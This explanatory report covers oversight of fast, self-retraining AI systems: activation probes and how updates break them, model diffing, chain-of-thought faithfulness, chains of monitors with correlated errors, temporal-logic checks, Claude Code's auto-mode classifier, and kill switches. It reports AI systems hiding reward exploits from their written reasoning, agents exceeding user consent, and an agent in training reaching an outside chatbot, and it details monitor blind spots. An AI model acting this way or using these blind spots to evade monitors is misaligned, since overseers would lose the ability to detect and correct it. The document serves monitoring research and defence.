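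One probe that used the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. The selected design's overall error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, the margins of error were wide, and no method caught every disguised attack. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

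The model did not change in these experiments, so a probe can fail just because users start sending longer files. Its engineers would not discover the failure by testing it on shorter files.

### Slower tools for investigations

Investigators often don't know in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* can help because it needs no labels. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

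$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Here the $d_i$ are the dictionary's entries, called features, and nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero. Researchers read the texts in which a feature is strongly active and give it a name, such as "passwords" or "apologies". These names are guesses, and the sum can also leave out much of the activation. McKenzie and colleagues chose probes partly because earlier work had found sparse autoencoders unreliable for monitoring.

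An *attribution graph* shows how features influence one another, from the input to the output, for a single prompt. In an example from Anthropic, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. This intervention is much stronger evidence than a probe's score because it shows that the model used the intermediate step. But *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding such a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words, and that the method captured just a fraction of the computation. At Tab's 2025 pace, a new checkpoint could replace the one under study before the analyst had finished one graph.

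A newer kind of tool describes activations in plain language, which is quicker to read but harder to trust. One model turns an activation into text, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text, and a close match counts as evidence that the text is accurate. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this check by changing specific claims in the descriptions to false ones. The match got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher because the test is not very sensitive, but a close match evidently shows only that a description has the right general topic, and its details may still be false.

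Even a correct explanation of one decision is weak evidence about millions of others. If an analyst explains 20 randomly chosen suggestions and finds a sound mechanism behind each, the rule of three still allows for a faulty mechanism behind up to 15% of all suggestions. The same model may also produce the same output through different mechanisms in different files. Explanations are more useful as a source of hypotheses. If a graph suggests that Tab copies passwords whenever a file's name contains "config", engineers can search the logs to count how often that happens, or train a probe to detect it and run that on all traffic.

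### Does a probe survive the next update?

A probe's direction and threshold come from one checkpoint. After an update, the same information may lie in a different direction, or every score may be slightly higher.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and kept them fixed while changing the models in 12 ways. Quantisation, which stores the parameters with less precision to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of comparisons. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, did so in at least 43%, and in about one comparison in seven it left the probe too inaccurate to use. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. In Duan's tests, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 for 8% of the probes that detect refusals but 57% of those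 that detect personal data, so a password probe might well be fragile too.

AUROC can also stay high while the probe becomes useless in practice, because AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks cases. If an update adds 2 to every score, harmful requests still rank above harmless ones, but many harmless ones now exceed the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, observed this in public models. Between the base version of Mistral-7B and the version trained to follow instructions, a probe's false alarm rate rose from 1% to 15%, while its AUROC fell by less than 0.006. On Tab's traffic, false alerts would rise from 4 million to 60 million a day. In another update, the probe's detection rate fell from 74% to 37%, and again its AUROC hardly changed. An overseer would notice 60 million alerts, but might mistake a sudden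 fall in alerts for an improvement.

Those updates were complete new releases, whereas a two-hour step of Tab's training changes the model far less. In *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), a probe for errors in tool calls had an AUROC of 0.986 on its own checkpoint and 0.982 on the next. A new dataset lowered the AUROC much more, to 0.77. Shire and Kim likewise found that four late training steps in two open models changed the false alarm rate by at most 22%.

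But small shifts can add up. In Dingeto's experiments on small models, probes performed close to chance after 1,500 further training steps. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, the distinction between reasoning and recalling facts could be read as well as before, but the direction representing it had rotated by about 63 degrees on average. By contrast, *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that reinforcement learning largely preserved the directions of seven concepts, including refusal and sycophancy, while supervised fine-tuning shifted several of them. The type of probe also matters. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one probe design for predicting whether a model would answer correctly kept an AUROC of about 0.75 from an early checkpoint to the last, while another design's AUROC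 fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

Where a probe reads the model may matter as well. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied what models represent about who wrote a text. Probes that read the activations of the text itself still worked on the final model with little loss in performance. At the last position, where the answer forms, even newly fitted probes did worse after the model was trained further, in four of six model families and on at least one set of texts. None of these studies trained a model every two hours on users' reactions, so a company like Cursor would have to measure how quickly its own probes become unreliable.

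### What refitting requires

The simplest remedy is to fit a new probe to each checkpoint. Duan found that this typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still in the model and only its location had changed. Refitting takes little computing, since Shire and Kim trained each of their probes on up to 4,000 prompts, and Tab handles more requests than that every second. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that, with the same number of labels, probes for true and false statements made fewer errors on later versions of one model.

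The labels are the harder part. A label that describes the input, such as "this file contains a password", stays correct for every future checkpoint, but one that describes the model's behaviour, such as "the model gave in to the user's wrong opinion", may be false for the next checkpoint, so someone has to label the new behaviour. Alpman and Altun encountered this problem when they moved probes between different models. Using 600 unlabelled sentences, they found the rotation that best matched one model's activations to the other's. Probes for several properties of the input kept at least 94% of their advantage over guessing. A probe for sycophancy dropped from an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.71, partly because the two models were sycophantic on different prompts. Their method is for cases where the original examples are gone. They write that when a company still has the examples, retraining takes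 few resources and is usually preferable.

Duan's least demanding repair also needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new checkpoints, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. Judged by AUROC, this repaired all 111 stale probes in one set of tests. However, when Shire and Kim tried the same kind of repair, the false alarm rate was often still off by a factor of more than 1.5, in either direction. They corrected the rate by scoring 1,000 stored harmless prompts on the new model and moving the threshold until the probe flagged 1% of them again. For the Mistral probe whose false alarms had jumped to 15%, this restored the 1% rate, but the probe then caught only 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update.

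An overseer of a system like Tab could reset every threshold automatically at each checkpoint, refit the probes daily, and keep labelled harmful examples to check that the detection rate has not fallen. The stored prompts used to reset the thresholds have to resemble current traffic, or the new thresholds will be wrong for real users.

Engineers should also keep the probe's score out of the reward. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that training against a fixed probe can lower its score without removing the undesired behaviour. Refitting the probe during training is meant to prevent this, but an overseer would still want a separate probe that training never uses.

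### Comparing checkpoints

The internal changes that make probes outdated can also be informative. *Model diffing* compares the internals of two versions of a model to identify what training changed, including changes that nobody has written a test for.

One approach applies the same sparse autoencoder to successive checkpoints. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the overlap between the features active in the original model and those active in later checkpoints fell smoothly from 100% to 72%, with the largest change in the layers nearest the output. The overlap measures how much the model changed but not whether the change was bad, and the autoencoder left about half of the variation in activations unexplained even in the original model. A *crosscoder* instead learns one dictionary of features for two versions of a model, so researchers can find features that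 only the newer version uses. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in 2025 that many of these apparently new features were artefacts of how the crosscoder was trained, so each one needs checking.

The most convincing result comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025). The paper studied versions of GPT-4o that had learned to give bad advice in one narrow field and then misbehaved in many others. Comparing activations before and after that training revealed a feature that had become stronger and was normally active in text about morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained model behave better, so it was a cause of the misbehaviour as well as a sign of it.

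Anthropic's *persona vectors* track traits that someone has named in advance, with fewer resources. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. An automatic procedure generates responses with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between their average activations, calculated in the same way as the direction of the simplest probe. Engineers can then measure how far each checkpoint has moved along the vector.

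In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on data that encouraged malice, sycophancy or made-up facts, and on data with flaws such as wrong answers to maths problems. How far a model shifted along a trait's vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait it showed after fine-tuning (coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97). *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* also found strong correlations between shifts in concept directions and changes in behaviour.

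A sycophancy vector might have helped OpenAI detect the flattery in GPT-4o before releasing that version. But these experiments involved deliberate and fairly large changes, and a single two-hour update would probably move a model too little to distinguish from noise. Engineers should therefore measure the shift from a fixed older checkpoint and apply statistical drift tests to it, as they should with test scores.

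Simpler comparisons are not yet reliable. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents a scanner that measures how clearly a model's activations separate harmful from harmless content. In 10 of 14 cases, the scanner correctly identified whether someone had altered the model's safety training. It can't detect alterations that leave the separation intact.

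### Written reasoning as evidence

Tab runs too fast to write out its reasoning, but many agents produce a chain of reasoning before they act. Reading it takes minutes instead of hours and needs no special tools, but it explains the agent's action only if it is what researchers call *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the answer.

One way to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful is to ask it the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Models trained to reason at length did better, but still usually left the hint out. In *Reasoning Models Don't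 Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with known gaps in the reward. The models learned to exploit the gaps almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

An admission in the reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of tasks, and its reasoning mentions the shortcut in a quarter of those. If a reviewer reads the reasoning for one task and finds no mention, the chance that the agent took the shortcut falls only from 10% to

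$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.75}{0.10 \times 0.75 + 0.90} \approx 7.7\%$$

The 2023 and 2025 percentages were measured on models that companies have since replaced, and the written reasoning of a system that retrains itself could become more or less faithful with any update. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. An overseer who relies on written reasoning should therefore repeat the hint test regularly.

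### Models that people can read directly

Many fast systems do not need these tools because they use much simpler models. Fraud checks and credit scores, for example, often rely on weighted sums or small decision trees, which run quickly and are simple enough for a person to inspect.

Copilot's 2022 filter was a logistic model with 11 inputs. Suppose such a filter gives a weight of 0.7 to whether the user accepted the previous suggestion. A previous acceptance then doubles the odds of acceptance, because $e^{0.7} \approx 2$. If an update raises the weight to 1.4, a previous acceptance quadruples the odds. An overseer can find that change by subtracting the old weights from the new ones, without any probe or dictionary of features.

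Even readable models can mislead. If two inputs nearly always occur together, such as a file's extension and its programming language, retraining can move weight from one to the other with hardly any effect on decisions. A model that combines hundreds of decision trees is too large to read as a whole, but engineers can still trace any single decision through it exactly.

GitHub Copilot's filter used a weighted sum to decide whether to show a code suggestion, though a weighted sum could not have written the suggestion. In Cursor's Tab, the model that writes the suggestions also decides whether to show them, so an overseer would have to infer the cut-off for showing one from the model's activations, and do so again after each update.

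## Can automated monitors replace human reviewers?

Automated monitors have to replace human reviewers for most decisions. One person can review about 480 of Tab's 400 million daily decisions, and the rest would go unchecked without monitors. People can still handle the few cases that the monitors pass on to them, and test whether the monitors pass on the right ones.

### A chain of checks

Engineers usually arrange monitors from fastest to slowest. Fixed rules, such as a pattern that matches the format of a password, take microseconds and run on every decision. A fast classifier, such as a probe on the model's activations, also runs on every decision and can catch cases that no pattern covers. A *judge*, which is a language model prompted to assess another system's output, may take seconds, so it receives only what the classifier flags. A person then reviews what the judge also flags.

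The cheap checks have to be extremely accurate because violations are rare. Suppose 400 of a day's 400 million decisions are real violations. The classifier flags 99% of them (its *recall*) and 0.1% of harmless decisions. If $p$ is the share of decisions that are violations, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.000001}{0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.001 \times 0.999999} \approx 0.1\%$$

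The classifier raises 396 true alerts and about 400,000 false ones. A judge with 99% recall and a 1% false alarm rate removes most of the false ones, but only if its errors are independent of the classifier's. For example, a folder of fake passwords for testing might set off false alarms in both. The last row of the table shows the result if the judge repeats a fifth of the classifier's false alarms.

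| Checks | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 396 | 400,000 | 0.1% | 834 |
| Classifier, then independent judge | 392 | 4,000 | 9% | 9 |
| Classifier, then judge with shared errors | 392 | 80,000 | 0.5% | 167 |

Even a perfect judge could not catch the four violations that the classifier misses in this chain, because the judge never receives them. Engineers can instead run several checks side by side and raise an alert if any of them flags a decision. A violation then escapes only if every check misses it, but the false alarms add up. Shared false alarms are therefore the main problem in a chain, while shared misses are the main problem when checks run side by side.

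### Do monitors make the same mistakes?

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree by chance. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they match in 82%. Researchers measure how far the observed match $c_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds the expected match $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

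If the two models match in 91% of cases, $k$ is 0.5, halfway between its values for independent and identical errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement. They applied it to 130 language models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them.

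The researchers also asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy, so a judge is most likely to accept the errors it would make itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from a small model in its own family and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against Llama's 51%).

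Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much the same with a simpler measure. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement was only about two percentage points higher when the models had the same developer, so using a judge from another company may not help much.

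*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether monitors make independent errors, using 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The monitors were a set of 174 text patterns and several language-model judges. The patterns missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, they would both miss 1.4% of these actions, close to the 1.3% they did both miss. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%, nearly five times as many.

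Yang converts such figures into an equivalent number of independent checks:

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

Here $P$ is the share of dangerous actions that every check misses, and $g$ is the geometric mean of the checks' separate miss rates. The two judges together were equivalent to about 1.3 independent checks, and the patterns combined with one judge were equivalent to about 2.1. This is presumably because patterns miss wording that nobody anticipated, whereas a language model misses a dangerous action when it misinterprets what the action does.

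A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to other checks. Yang added patterns for cloud services to the existing set, which cut the set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses. The addition caught nothing that three judges together had let through. However, a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 86% of dangerous actions caught a few that the three judges had let through.

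The near-independence of patterns and judges may not carry over to other settings. Their developers had tuned the patterns on part of the test data. The patterns missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions from fields the developers had not targeted. In another outside test, every check missed most cases, and a pairing of patterns and judge was only about halfway to independence. Nobody was trying to evade the checks, either. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, a 2026 research agenda, still lists as a key unanswered question whether the protective layers around agents fail independently enough.

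### What diversity gains

Adding more judges of the same kind brings little. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula values them at

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They were worth 2.2 votes, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the judges had erred independently and 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases.

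A panel of AI judges can outperform its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops. Because their errors were correlated, the 21 were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

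Comparing answers from several models helps most when their wrong answers differ. Liu's *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used the most common answer among models from different developers to choose among 12 solutions that one model wrote for each of 30 competition mathematics problems. This method chose a correct solution for 57% of the problems, compared with 37% for a majority vote among the 12 solutions. On graduate science questions, the advantage was less than three percentage points and could have been due to chance. On a broad knowledge test, all the models gave the same wrong answer to 14% of the questions, so comparing their answers could not reveal those errors.

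Monitors from different suppliers can still make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. Replacing the original judge with the arrangement whose errors differed most from its own improved accuracy by 10 points, while the arrangement with the most similar errors improved it by 3. The comparison covered only six arrangements, but it supports measuring how much two monitors' errors overlap on labelled cases instead of counting suppliers.

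Withholding some information from a monitor may also help. Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent, Claude Code, receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic found that including the explanations and the results of commands made the monitor worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* cites a similar finding, in which a judge's confident errors rose from 1.5% to 7.9% on elaborately written wrong answers.

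### Checking sequences against formal rules

Some violations consist of several harmless steps in the wrong order. An agent may read a password file and may upload a report, but perhaps it should not send anything out after reading the file until a person approves. Alamdari and colleagues designed TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance) for such requirements. It uses linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, in which the example becomes

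$$\Box\,(\text{secret} \rightarrow (\neg\text{send} \;\mathcal{U}\; \text{approve}))$$

The box means "always", the arrow "implies", $\neg$ "not" and $\mathcal{U}$ "until". Whenever the agent reads a secret, it must not send anything until someone approves.

At each step, a *labeller* determines which of the basic facts are true. The labeller can be an ordinary program or a language model that answers narrow questions such as "Does this command send data outside?" TRAC then rewrites the rule into what the remaining steps must satisfy, a technique called progression. Call the full rule $\varphi$:

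| Step | Agent's action | Facts that are true | What the remaining steps must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens a password file | secret | $(\neg\text{send} \;\mathcal{U}\; \text{approve}) \wedge \varphi$ |
| 2 | Runs the tests | none | $(\neg\text{send} \;\mathcal{U}\; \text{approve}) \wedge \varphi$ |
| 3 | Uploads a report | send | False |

When the formula becomes false, TRAC reports a violation and the steps that led to it. If a person had approved at step 3, the extra condition would have disappeared, leaving only $\varphi$. The rewritten formula holds everything the monitor needs to remember, so it doesn't matter whether the upload comes two steps or two thousand steps after the agent opens the file. A variant resets after each violation and continues monitoring.

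Alamdari and colleagues prove that if the labels are correct, nothing that happens later could remedy a violation that TRAC reports. In rare cases, TRAC can leave its verdict open even though the outcome is already certain.

One study compared TRAC with language models acting as judges, which read whole logs and looked for violations themselves. The logs came from agents that planned deliveries, cooked in a text game and took measurements in a simulated laboratory. TRAC with a small model as labeller matched or beat the largest judges. Giving the judges the correct labels did not reliably help, so their difficulty lay in reasoning about the order of events. The study used TRAC with perfect labels to produce the answer key, which may favour TRAC wherever a judge could reasonably read a rule differently.

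A separate test with artificial logs avoids that problem. The task was to detect whether event B ever followed event A. The accuracy of smaller models began to fall when the events were about 10 steps apart, and eventually approached the level of guessing. Frontier models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy also fell when the rule allowed 16 alternative sequences.

TRAC's reliability depends on the accuracy of its labels. The language models labelled 98% to 99% of facts correctly in the laboratory, 87% to 99% in the cooking game and 77% to 79% in the delivery task. Even at 99% accuracy, a log with 100 labels has only a 37% chance of containing no errors if errors are independent, though many errors would not affect the verdict.

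Other requirements can't be expressed as such rules. "Give helpful answers" doesn't break down into clear facts, and detecting a slight tilt towards one vendor's library requires statistics because the tilt is a matter of proportions. Alamdari and colleagues leave fairness and other quantitative properties to future work, and warn that formal rules can miss much of a social concept. Someone also has to decide which rules to write and whose interests they protect. Formal rules do have an advantage for a system that retrains itself, because they refer to events rather than the model's parameters, so the same rule applies to every checkpoint.

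### How Anthropic monitors its coding agent

Anthropic has published detailed figures on Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission requests with a chain of automated checks made up of fixed rules and a language-model classifier. The rules let file reads and searches through. Edits inside the user's project also skip the classifier, because programmers can review and undo them later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which works in two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, and if it flags an action, the same model examines the action again with written reasoning.

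The check runs before the action, so a violation it catches never takes effect. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions, or ends the session if nobody is present.

The filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, and the reasoning stage reduced this to 0.4%. The two stages share a model and nearly all of their instructions, so a second check can remove most false alarms without using a different model, at least when the filter is deliberately overcautious. But the reasoning stage also cleared some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% would still be too high for a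 system like Tab, where it would mean 1.6 million false alerts a day.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared version history. The user could have quickly clarified the request. People remain useful in such cases because they know what they meant, even if they are poor at spotting dangerous commands.

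In the experiment with planted commands described earlier, inattentive people added little to the classifier. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. According to Anthropic, the testers blocked only six of the other 116. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Reviewers who see only a few doubtful cases might do much better, but the experiment did not test that.

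Anthropic also studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and because a model graded the harm. At one customer, Gusto, the monitor blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the monitor is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

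An outside stress test produced much worse results. According to besthub.dev's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode failed to block 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%), partly because some never reached the classifier. Among those that should have reached it, the miss rate was still 70%. The testers designed the scenarios to be difficult, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, so neither 81% nor 17% is a general miss rate. The gap between them shows how much the result depends on which cases the testers choose.

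### How to test a monitor

Real violations are too rare to measure precisely the share a monitor catches. With nine misses in 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Engineers can instead test the monitor with planted violations, as with human reviewers. By the rule of three, a monitor that catches all 300 planted violations probably misses no more than 1% of similar violations.

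Developers tend to improve a monitor on the same cases they use to test it, so better results may not carry over to new cases. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks it had kept secret. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the secret set are the best evidence that the improvement extends beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen, although an agent's real mistakes may look quite different.

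To find violations nobody thought to plant, people also have to label some decisions that raised no alert. A random sample can reveal only a massive failure, since reviewers would have to check three million decisions and find no violations to rule out even 400 missed violations a day. They can search more efficiently among decisions that scored just below the alert threshold, and use a smaller random sample to look for violations the monitor scored as perfectly safe.

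Engineers need to test the monitor again after every update, but rerunning the old cases is not always enough. If Tab changes and its monitor doesn't, the monitor will give the same verdicts on the same stored cases, so engineers need fresh outputs from the new checkpoint, with new labels. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge against correct answers, since a judge's errors depend on the model it assesses. Running 1,000 test cases on each of Tab's 12 to 16 daily checkpoints would add at most 4% to the judge's workload in the example. Labelling 1,000 cases would take one person two days, so people could realistically label only a few from each checkpoint.

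The monitor can also change without its user's knowledge. In 50 of 112 batches in Yang's experiment, the provider ran a different version of one judge than the version requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was a field that recorded the model's version with each answer. A company that rents its judge should therefore log that field and repeat its tests whenever the version changes.

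### Who monitors the monitor?

If people need a monitor because they cannot trust a model, they may need a second monitor to check the first, and so on without end. Adding another language model does not solve this problem, particularly if it shares the errors of the model it checks. The usual reply is that each level can be easier to check than the one below it.

A monitor can be simpler than the system it checks. TRAC's progression step consists of a few rewriting rules with a mathematical proof, and an engineer could read Yang's 174 patterns in a day. TRAC may still depend on a language model for its labels, but those labels answer narrow yes-or-no questions, which people can test far more easily than a general judgement that an agent behaved well.

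A monitor can also change more slowly than the system it monitors. Engineers who revise a monitor once a month have a month to test each version. In that time, Tab at its 2025 pace goes through 360 to 480 checkpoints. The monitor's owners still have to update it as users and software change, or it will become outdated. Comparing each new version with a fixed reference before approving it would guard against a gradual loss of recall.

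Giving a monitor to a separate team or outside company removes a conflict of interest, because a team that earns its bonus from accepted suggestions has a reason to loosen a monitor that blocks them. Anthropic builds auto mode's classifier, runs it on its own model and publishes the results, so Apollo's secret test set is valuable even though Apollo doesn't operate the monitor. But Kim and colleagues' results suggest that independent owners can still buy models with the same blind spots.

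The chain of monitors checking monitors can end at a level small enough for people to examine directly, such as a list of rules and a thousand labelled cases. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The people who examine that last level can also be wrong, and a kind of violation that nobody thought to define, plant as a test or label can pass every check below them.

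## How can the system be limited or stopped in time?

When a fault gets past every check, something has to contain it while the system is running. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital had limits, a monitoring screen and engineers on duty, but its faulty software still ran for 45 minutes.

### What went wrong at Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a faulty software installation at Knight. The firm's order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched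 Power Peg on.

Power Peg originally stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and did not retest Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server therefore kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. From 212 small customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

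Knight could have caught the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

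In one attempt at a fix, the engineers made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began running Power Peg too. The rollback failed because the old code was the dangerous part, although rolling back is usually a sensible response to a bad update. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and that its engineers had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

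### A bound on the harm

Suppose a system makes at most $r$ decisions per second and each can do at most $h$ of harm. Let $T_d$ be the time from the first harmful decision to the alert, $T_j$ the time people take to judge the alert and decide to intervene, and $T_s$ the time from that decision until the system actually stops. The total harm $H$ then satisfies

$$H \le r \times h \times (T_d + T_j + T_s)$$

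The bound assumes that people notice the fault and that $h$ includes any harm that appears later. A leaked password, for example, can cause damage long after the system has stopped.

Knight made about 1,500 trades per second and lost about $115 on each, or roughly $10 million a minute. These averages do not give a worst case. Senior staff saw the growing position at the opening, so most of the 45 minutes went on judging the problem and stopping it.

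| Safeguard | What it reduces |
|---|---|
| Limit on a single action | Harm per decision, $h$ |
| Rate limit, or release to a small share of users | Decisions per second, $r$ |
| Faster monitor | Detection time, $T_d$ |
| Automatic pause | Judgement time, $T_j$ |
| Kill switch | Stopping time, $T_s$ |
| Limit on the total | $H$ itself, whatever the other values |

Halving $r$ or $h$ halves the bound, but the benefit of shortening one of the three times depends on its share of the total. According to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026), an alert fired at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, about 12 minutes after an agent in training first reached an outside chatbot. A member of staff acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The training run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Instant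 detection would have saved about 7% of the total time, whereas a working automatic stop would have saved over 90%. A system as fast as Tab would make about 45 million decisions in those 162 minutes.

### Limits on single actions and on totals

ESMA's 2026 briefing lists five automatic checks that EU trading rules require before an order reaches the market. A price collar rejects orders too far from the current price. The other four checks limit an order's value, its volume, the number of messages a firm sends, and how often a strategy can repeat itself automatically.

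A cap on the size of each order would not have saved Knight, because its unwanted trades averaged about 99 shares and would have passed almost any reasonable limit. ESMA expects firms to apply limits to the parent order as well as its child orders, and to compare the running total of child orders with the amount the parent order called for. One stated purpose is to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop, as happened at Knight.

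If Knight had linked the account's $2 million limit to its order system, the limit could have ended the incident almost at once. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million per second on average, so the account would have passed the limit in under a second. At the 7% rate Knight lost on the full $6.65 billion, the loss on $2 million would have been about $140,000. Some orders would already have been on their way to the market, so the actual loss would have been higher. The account also held positions from several sources, and a strict limit might sometimes have blocked legitimate trades.

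The same problem arises when many AI agents work in parallel. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If each of 10,000 agents may spend $10, together they may spend $100,000.

A limit on a total is harder to enforce than a limit on a single action because the processes have to share a count. Suppose a group of agents has spent $900 of a $1,000 budget. Two agents check the balance at the same moment, each sees $100 left, and each spends it, bringing the total to $1,100. To prevent this, the system must reserve the money before an agent acts and release it if the action fails. Knight's position limits for some trading groups had a similar gap because they did not count orders that it had sent but not yet completed.

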